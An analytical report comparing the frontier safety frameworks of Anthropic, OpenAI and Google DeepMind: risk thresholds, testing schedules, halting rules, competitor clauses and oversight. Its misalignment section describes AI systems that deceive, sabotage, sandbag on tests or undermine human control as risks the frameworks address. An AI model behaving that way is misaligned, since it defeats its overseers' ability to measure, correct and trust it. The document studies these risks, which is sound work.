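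The choice of evidence can also change how the companies rank. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looked beyond the frameworks to evidence such as safety research and published test results, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, but that doesn't mean the company was doing more for safety.

### The texts beside the EU Code of Practice

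METR's December 2025 edition also compares the companies' wording with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign and follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The Code is a useful comparison because it isn't based on any one company's framework. Under the Code, developers sort each serious risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be one the model hasn't reached.

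SaferAI did not grade the frameworks against the Code, although it says that some of its criteria resemble the Code's provisions. The criterion closest to the Code's requirement for measurable tiers is whether a company defines its thresholds in numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 25% on it, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. A threshold can be measurable without being a number, so these scores don't show that any company fails the Code's requirement. They also give no evidence that Anthropic meets it better than OpenAI does.

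### What version 3 has changed

METR and SaferAI both assessed Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025. In it, Anthropic promised publicly that it would not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has replaced version 3.0 of its framework with 3.1, so of the three companies only OpenAI still has the framework that METR and SaferAI read.

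Neither comparison seems to have been redone. By June 2026, METR had updated its online list of policies to version 3.1 of Anthropic's. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, still cites the December 2025 edition of METR's review.

Stelling and colleagues mention version 3 but do not rescore it. They note that Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments and credit the company with explaining its reasons publicly and at length. Under version 2.2, Anthropic scored 50% on the criterion for halting development, which contributed about 1.6 points to its total. If version 3 scored zero on that criterion and every other score stayed the same, Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI.

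The other scores would probably change too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review of the company's Risk Reports, including how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get. Version 2.2 promised outside reviews only of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. The company could therefore gain marks for outside scrutiny while losing them for halting, and its total might barely change even though it had given up a much more demanding promise.

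The GovAI rubric would separate these effects, because it has no overall grade. Anthropic has described the new policy as an attempt at "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", which should help its grade for feasibility. A grader could reasonably give it a lower mark than before for credibility, which concerns whether the policy would still keep risks acceptable.

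An overall score can also fail to reflect the loss of a single commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes that developers made to their frameworks without fully disclosing them, found that version 3.0 dropped a commitment to delete model weights. Anthropic had announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments as a class, but the announcement did not mention this one.

One graded comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), postdates version 3 and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, writes that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-makers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall scores as 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (C)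 for Google DeepMind.

The order is the same as SaferAI's, but these grades are for whole companies and combine the frameworks with other evidence, such as the harms a company's products have caused and its preparations for severe failures. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic still came first, so its place in this index is poor evidence that its current text is the strictest.

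## Where is Anthropic's text more specific than its rivals', and where is it less?

METR and SaferAI compared versions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced. Among the current versions (Anthropic's 3.4, OpenAI's 2 and Google DeepMind's 3.1), Anthropic's is the most specific about novel biological weapons and about AI systems that automate AI research. It is the least specific about cyberattacks, for which it sets no threshold, and its highest security standard is only a recommendation to the industry.

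A threshold can be demanding because it is low and models reach it early, or because it leads to expensive safeguards. Outsiders may still be unable to tell whether a model has crossed it. A useful standard for this is the UK government's 2023 test of whether several observers with the same information would agree.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The companies' main thresholds differ in who the model helps, what that help lets them do, and what they could have done without it.

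| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and deploying it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
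| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or letting the model make a biological threat by itself | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

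Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most exact of these, and its footnotes clarify most of the loose terms. A well-resourced team, for example, might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The model would have to replace the expertise of world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds.

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons is looser. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, but Anthropic doesn't explain how much help is significant, or compared with what. OpenAI's High threshold covers almost the same danger and uses an equally vague word, "meaningful", but it specifies the baseline. The help must go beyond what a novice could get from unlimited use of 2021 tools.

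A fixed baseline matters because models often improve in small steps. A company that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a significant increase, even if the steps added up to a great deal of help. Anthropic's wording would allow this kind of comparison, though the company doesn't seem to read its threshold that way, since it plans to keep its ASL-3 protections in place for this danger.

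OpenAI's High threshold is probably also lower than Anthropic's. A model that helped a novice produce a known chemical agent, but was no use in dispersing it, could reach High. It might not reach Anthropic's threshold, which requires help with deploying a weapon as well as with making or obtaining it. OpenAI's Critical threshold, unlike Anthropic's thresholds, covers the case where a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Observers could agree more easily on whether a model had done this than on whether its help was significant.

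Google DeepMind's threshold is the least exact. It depends on "reference scenarios" that the company doesn't describe and a "severe scale" that it doesn't quantify. The threshold is broader than the others, though, because it includes radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI treats those as a subject for research, and Anthropic has no threshold for them.

Google DeepMind also has a lower threshold, a Tracked Capability Level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the earlier trigger but points out that the company doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. Google DeepMind may therefore act earlier than either rival, but the wording is too vague to show whether it has to do so.

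An outsider couldn't tell whether a model had crossed any of these thresholds, even Anthropic's detailed one. A direct test would mean giving the model to a well-funded team and seeing whether the team designed a weapon as deadly as COVID-19. Nobody should run that test, so testers use proxies, such as questions about laboratory work. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed its threshold.

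OpenAI describes its proxies more fully. Its tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release. For each automated test, the company decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. But the framework doesn't include those scores, and OpenAI weighs them against "the totality of available evidence". The Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed the same text in November and found no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and specific tests.

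### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research could increase the danger of new models faster than companies can prepare for it. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for this risk if either of two conditions holds.

One condition is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for up to $5 billion a year would meet this condition.

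The other is acceleration, which requires AI progress to reach double its normal rate. In Anthropic's example, a developer triples its computing power in a normal year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold effective scale-up. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the developer would need a 9 × 9 = 81-fold effective scale-up in a year, not an 18-fold one.

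That would be hard to achieve through automated research alone. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three years of progress at the normal rate of tripling each year. In this example, automation would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of progress overall.

Anthropic requires the new rate to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

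A constant rate of progress never meets the acceleration condition, however much of the work AI does. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its normal rate, but AI tools kept it steady. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that such a trend might continue instead of speeding up. This clarification makes the threshold more exact but also harder to reach.

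| Threshold | Doing researchers' work | Speeding up AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Replaces its entire research staff, at up to 5 times the cost | Double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | Has the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No separate condition |
| OpenAI, Critical | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
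| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | No separate condition | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Automates the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | No separate condition |

Anthropic's speed condition, a doubling of the rate of progress, is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's example is a jump as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks, which implies that the original jump took about 20. At double the rate, the same jump would take about ten weeks. If the two companies' measures of progress are roughly comparable, that would meet Anthropic's condition but fall well short of OpenAI's.

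However, OpenAI's High threshold is lower than either and requires stronger security when a model reaches it. Anthropic has no early threshold for automated research, though it accepts that adding one "may be sensible". Google DeepMind's automation threshold resembles Anthropic's substitution condition but is more open to interpretation, because "any team" could mean one team or every team. Google DeepMind's cost condition is harder to meet than Anthropic's, so an expensive model would reach Anthropic's threshold first.

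Anthropic's definition is the most exact overall, but an outsider would struggle to apply it. Anthropic doesn't name an index for measuring progress in "aggregate capabilities", and only the company has good evidence of how much its models contribute to research. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's Critical threshold is a little easier to check because it measures progress against the gap between two public models, o1 and o3. But outsiders can't see when work on a model began, and they might disagree about whether two later models differ by as much.

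For now, outsiders mostly have to wait for Anthropic to announce that it has activated part of its policy. It did so in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report.

### Cyberattacks, manipulation and misalignment

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. None is about cyberattacks. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover at least the dangers discussed in the policy, so the company can include hacking, but the policy doesn't set a level of hacking ability that would require it to act.

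The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber offence, but other Anthropic documents cover it. The company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for a Californian law, includes cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating models. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed legislation that names offensive cyber operations as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. It is odd for a company to ask legislators to cover a danger for which its own main safety policy has no threshold.

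OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks are the most exact of the three. Its High threshold covers a model that removes a bottleneck on cyberattacks, for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind has one threshold, for "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", and doesn't define "sufficient" or "high impact".

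OpenAI has already applied its Critical threshold. It first reported that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, then concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model had met the threshold. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI also said researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla, its developer, classified as high severity.

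Outsiders can check more of this than of claims about biological weapons, because software developers can confirm that a flaw is real and judge how serious it is. But Firefox and Linux are only two systems, and OpenAI's researchers were using the model to find the Firefox flaws. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether the model could attack "many" critical systems without human intervention. That would require records of how it worked.

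A more exact threshold can still be set at the wrong level. AI Lab Watch was moderately worried about OpenAI's thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, the High level for cyberattacks is the only High level that requires safeguards against a misaligned model. If OpenAI has set that threshold too high, it may also introduce those safeguards too late.

Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold for manipulation covers a model that can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Outsiders would find it very hard to agree on when a model had reached that threshold. OpenAI excludes persuasion because it thinks the risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and it relies instead on its usage rules and misuse investigations.

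Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on both a model's abilities and how people use it. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system can act independently and deceive well enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage. The sabotage must make a later global catastrophe irreversibly and "substantially" more likely. An unchanged model could therefore cross the threshold if Anthropic let it edit the code that trains its successors. Counting access makes sense because the danger depends on it as well as on ability, but outsiders usually can't see what access a model has inside the company.

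Google DeepMind's threshold concerns stealth and a model's awareness of its situation. A model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The GovAI reviewer calls this notably vague and can't tell which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The threshold may still be demanding, because a company that is unsure has to treat it as crossed. Anthropic's wording is more exact, though "plausible" leaves the company much discretion.

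OpenAI has no misalignment threshold, but it has research categories for related abilities, such as undermining safeguards and what it calls sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Some of the responses it describes are quite specific. If a model might be sandbagging, for example, OpenAI would either find a way to draw out its real abilities or assume a cautious upper limit on them. But OpenAI labels these only as potential responses.

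### When the companies test

Anthropic is more specific than its rivals about when it reports. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and outsiders can check whether it does. Each report must describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication.

The schedule still leaves gaps. If Anthropic releases a model on 2 June, and its 1 July Risk Report covers only models as of 1 June, no Risk Report has to cover the new model until the next one on 1 January, almost seven months after its release. System cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, may fill the gap. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, but it decides whether a model fits that description.

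Once Anthropic determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The deadline is exact, but it runs from Anthropic's own determination, so if the company takes three months to reach that conclusion, it still has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic's policy has no general rule that the company must test each model before releasing it, and it no longer includes the testing schedule that earned Anthropic 100% from SaferAI. OpenAI's framework requires every covered model to go through a set of automated tests before deployment, and this rule covers major new AI agents that only OpenAI's employees use. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

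OpenAI is also the most specific about how hard its testers have to try to find out what a model can do. They should use the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Anthropic promises only "significant effort" in looking for evidence of risk, while Google DeepMind "seek[s] to apply appropriate" supporting software and computing power.

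Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It can give the model to a small group of trusted testers without this assessment if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Later versions require a new assessment only if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. OpenAI's rule is more demanding, though outsiders can't confirm that either company ran its tests on time and correctly.

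### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic sets the most concrete minimum for safeguards against misuse. For known biological and chemical weapons, it plans to keep filters "at least as robust" as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. A tester with access to both could check this by running the same attacks against the old and new filters. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses.

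Despite this minimum, Anthropic can in many cases change a safeguard without breaking the policy if it reports the change. It describes these plans as an overview of commitments it makes elsewhere, not as additional ones. There, it promises either to keep using the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

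OpenAI describes a wider range of safeguards, with possible ways to measure each one. For example, it might measure how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak, or how often experts get past a filter with a given amount of effort. OpenAI's framework requires the company to set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard it chooses, but doesn't specify any of these levels. OpenAI also warns readers not to treat its examples as a "definitive checklist".

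Google DeepMind's framework lists fewer examples than Anthropic's but more factors to consider when judging the remaining risk, including how many people will use the model and whether competitors have released similar models with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply their standards, "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" respectively, to their own decisions. Anthropic's equivalent is a recommendation that developers in general provide a "strong argument" that a catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it.

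### Security of model weights

Google DeepMind is the most exact about how strong an attacker its security should withstand, using RAND's numbered security levels. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends level 2+, which it added to RAND's scale and which includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and level 4 for models that fully automate AI research. RAND's level 4 is meant to protect against theft by state-level attackers.

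Google DeepMind's security levels are recommendations for the whole field, and the company doesn't have to meet them in every case. It can also proceed if it judges its security "adequate", for instance because competitors protect similar models no better. Readers therefore know which level Google DeepMind thinks is right but can't assume the company has reached it.

Anthropic also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can help create novel weapons and for those that automate research. That is more than Google DeepMind recommends for weapons. But this is again a recommendation to the industry, and in its own plan for novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Since version 2.2, its ASL-3 security standard hasn't required protection against sophisticated insiders. For automated research, Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects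 on security and detailed logs of all its critical AI development work. It could put a great deal of effort into these plans without ever bringing its security up to SL4.

OpenAI names no RAND security level but lists practices that it "will require" for High models, including multi-factor authentication, security staff on call around the clock, and regular checks by independent auditors. It also says that more than one person "should" approve changes to critical infrastructure. An auditor could check most of these practices. But many are ordinary at large technology companies, and a company could follow all of them and still be unable to stop a determined government from stealing its models.

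OpenAI's text has no security standard for Critical models and only requires the company to halt development until there is one. The rewrite that Constantin reported could add one.

| Point | Most exact | Demands most | Could an outsider tell that a company had crossed the threshold or followed the rule? | Evaluative words that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless Google DeepMind's lower threshold proves stricter | No | Anthropic: "significantly help"; OpenAI: "meaningful"; Google DeepMind: "severe scale" |
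| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | OpenAI | No | Anthropic: "functionally substitute"; OpenAI: "highly dangerous"; Google DeepMind has no separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Anthropic on speed; OpenAI for its early threshold | Hardly; OpenAI's comparison with 2024 is the easiest to check | Anthropic: "plausible"; OpenAI: "superhuman"; Google DeepMind: "substantially" |
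| Cyberattacks | OpenAI | OpenAI | Partly, from confirmed software flaws | OpenAI: "reasonably hardened"; Google DeepMind: "sufficient uplift"; Anthropic has no threshold |
| Manipulation | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | No | Google DeepMind: "substantially"; the others have no threshold |
| Misalignment | Anthropic | Possibly Google DeepMind | No | Anthropic: "plausible"; Google DeepMind: "significantly"; OpenAI has no threshold |
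| Timing of tests and reports | Anthropic on reports; OpenAI on tests | OpenAI | Yes for Anthropic's regular reports; otherwise no | Anthropic: "significantly more capable"; OpenAI: "plausible chance"; Google DeepMind: "meaningful new capabilities" |
| Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic | OpenAI | No | Anthropic: "strong argument"; OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize"; Google DeepMind: "acceptable level" |
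| Security | Google DeepMind on the level; OpenAI on practices | Google DeepMind, if it follows its own recommendations | Only through an audit | Anthropic: "roughly in line"; OpenAI: "robust"; Google DeepMind: "adequate" |

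## What must each company do when safeguards are not ready?

OpenAI has the firmest rules on halting of the three companies. Its framework bars it from releasing a High model, or continuing to develop a Critical one, without adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind has a rule about release but very little on development. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as Williams and Freund recount. Its current policy requires a delay only for models that automate AI research, and only in two competitive situations.

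### When work has to stop

OpenAI can keep training a model it rates High if it has suitable security controls, but it can't deploy the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the High rating is for cyberattacks, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It could meet this requirement just by writing them down, but a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI therefore needs working safeguards to continue development.

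OpenAI's duty to halt arguably never took effect, because the company had already written the requirements it thought necessary by the time it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives 7 August as the day the company determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI stopped a good deal of work that summer, but it chose which work to stop. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, and announced on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold.

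OpenAI then decided for itself that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection may catch some of the remaining 8.5%. The framework doesn't set a passing score, so a reader can't tell whether 85% would have been enough.

Google DeepMind's policy is to release a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. SaferAI gave the clause on halting development in version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework a score of only 10%.

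Anthropic puts its halting clauses in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Two situations require a delay:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
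- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does.

Anthropic's duty to delay while in the lead lasts only as long as it believes its lead is significant, and delaying tends to shrink that lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and its safeguards need another year of work. If its rivals keep going while it waits, the lead will be gone after eight months, and the duty will lapse with at least four months of safety work left.

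Anthropic's other duty, to match its competitors, applies only if every relevant competitor gives it strong evidence of safety. If there were four such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, all four would do so only about 41% of the time.

Neither duty applies if even one careless rival is close behind. Several companies are developing similar models at about the same time, so this could easily be the usual situation. Anthropic explains the gap as a response to a collective action problem, because if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

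The policy has some weaker provisions for other situations. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Since April 2026, the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The current wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so.

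### How a rival's conduct changes the rules

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, treated competition as grounds for an emergency exception. A footnote let the company substantially loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

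Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors, so the rival no longer had to be malicious or the catastrophe imminent. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

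Both versions required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards and described when it could relax that requirement. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's duty to delay has existed or not depending on what its rivals do.

OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025. It covers a rival that develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

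1. rigorously confirms that this has happened;
2. assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. publicly acknowledges the change; and
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards when a rival was about to cross a threshold, whereas OpenAI must confirm that a rival has already crossed one. Anthropic also set no minimum level for the lowered safeguards.

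A new clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's release of a similar model, but not below the rival's level. Fortune (2025) made this change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model in that situation, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards were strong enough.

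OpenAI's framework also has a less visible competitor provision. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not have to announce that it is relying on this factor or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It could therefore decide that its safeguards were sufficient because of a rival's release, without formally using the competitor clause.

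The most important difference between the two current texts is what happens when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it can confirm that a rival has acted. Anthropic's duty to delay doesn't begin until it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and the company warns that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. Since AI companies keep much of their work secret, this uncertainty will tend to leave OpenAI's requirements in force and keep Anthropic's duty from starting.

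The reasoning behind competitor clauses is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make a weapon, an attacker can use that one, and a second model with similar abilities may add little risk. But a misaligned model adds a new danger even if a rival has one too. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should account for this difference if the company applies it honestly. Anthropic's appendix covers models that automate research, where misalignment is a central worry, yet it drops the duty to delay if a rival is careless, without requiring any test of how much risk Anthropic would add.

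### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft each Risk Report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide what to do about development and deployment. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards.

The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Such an analysis is an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk given what other developers' models already do. Requiring more approval for that argument is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to use it. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. The board and the trust also approve only the report, not the release, and since Risk Reports don't come out with each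 model, a model could be in use before either body votes.

The reports must include much that a company might prefer to leave out. For each danger, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold and is meeting its own recommendations to the industry. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies on marginal risk while the absolute risk across the industry is high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic could go ahead with a model it considered very dangerous, but it would have to publish an explanation.

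Outside review is mandatory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. A report on a model that could help design biological weapons but couldn't automate research would not require outside review, however much Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's officers, its board or the trust judge whether redactions are significant. The rule gives Anthropic a reason to redact less, because a report that readers can properly assess needs no outside reviewer. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, though that review may be private.

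Anthropic specifies who can do these reviews and what they can see. Neither reviewers nor the people above them in their organisation can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

The review timetable is weaker. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, then asks for comments within 30 days. A review could therefore arrive 37 days after the board received the report. The board doesn't have to wait for it, though Anthropic will "try to work toward" having reviews finished first.

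About once a year, a separate outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could report that a Risk Report was late, but judging the report's reasoning is outside the review's scope.

OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group a larger role before each release. The group reviews the test results and safeguards, and can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protection. But OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can accept "any residual risks" and make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them "where necessary".

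OpenAI's framework lets its board overturn any decision made under it, while Anthropic's policy requires board approval only in one kind of case. In that case Anthropic's check is more certain, because its board has to vote, whereas OpenAI's board has to choose to intervene. OpenAI commits to very little outside review. Its advisory group "may opt" for independent opinions, and the company will use outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants them and they are available.

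In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind stopped naming three internal councils, which covered AGI safety, responsibility and safety, and trust and compliance. They may still review its response to a dangerous model, but an outsider can't tell whether the company has bypassed them.

OpenAI's practice has gone beyond its framework since the summer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to advance from research to internal use and then to release. That month, OpenAI also began letting four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols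 set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

These practices could turn out stricter than anything in the three frameworks, especially a required review between stages. But OpenAI describes them in blog posts, and in September it was still working on a framework to codify its rules for training. The November post also says only that OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

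The companies can also change their rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which can object but can't block them. OpenAI's procedure is looser. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and leadership decides, so the chief executive can amend the framework without a board vote, although the board could reverse the change. OpenAI has to review the text at least once a year, but unlike Anthropic, it doesn't promise to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

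### What the clauses demand, request or allow

Coggins and colleagues used affordance analysis to reach the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). The method comes from the study of technology and sorts an object's features by how strongly they steer its users. In its terms, a car that won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt "demands" the belt, a car that beeps until the driver fastens it "requests" the belt, and a car with a belt but no alarm "allows" the driver to wear it.

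When they sorted OpenAI's clauses this way, they found that the framework requests evaluations for only a small minority of known AI risks. It also allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities. In their view, the framework guarantees none of the mitigations it describes, because someone at OpenAI can always decide otherwise.

That conclusion depends partly on how the framework's provisions fit together. High models "must have" adequate safeguards before deployment. Coggins and colleagues are right that leadership could override this requirement through its power to accept any residual risk. On a narrower reading, though, that power covers only the risk left once safeguards have sufficiently minimized it, so the requirement still applies. The framework doesn't specify which reading is correct, and OpenAI's leadership would decide.

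A guarantee is also a very high standard for a voluntary policy. Any company that can amend its own framework will fail it, so the finding can't show that OpenAI's framework is weaker than its rivals'. The sorting itself is more useful for comparison. Applied to five clauses in Anthropic's policy, it gives the following results:

| What Anthropic's clause covers | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
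| Publishing a Risk Report every three to six months | Demand | The duty has no conditions, and anyone can check the dates |
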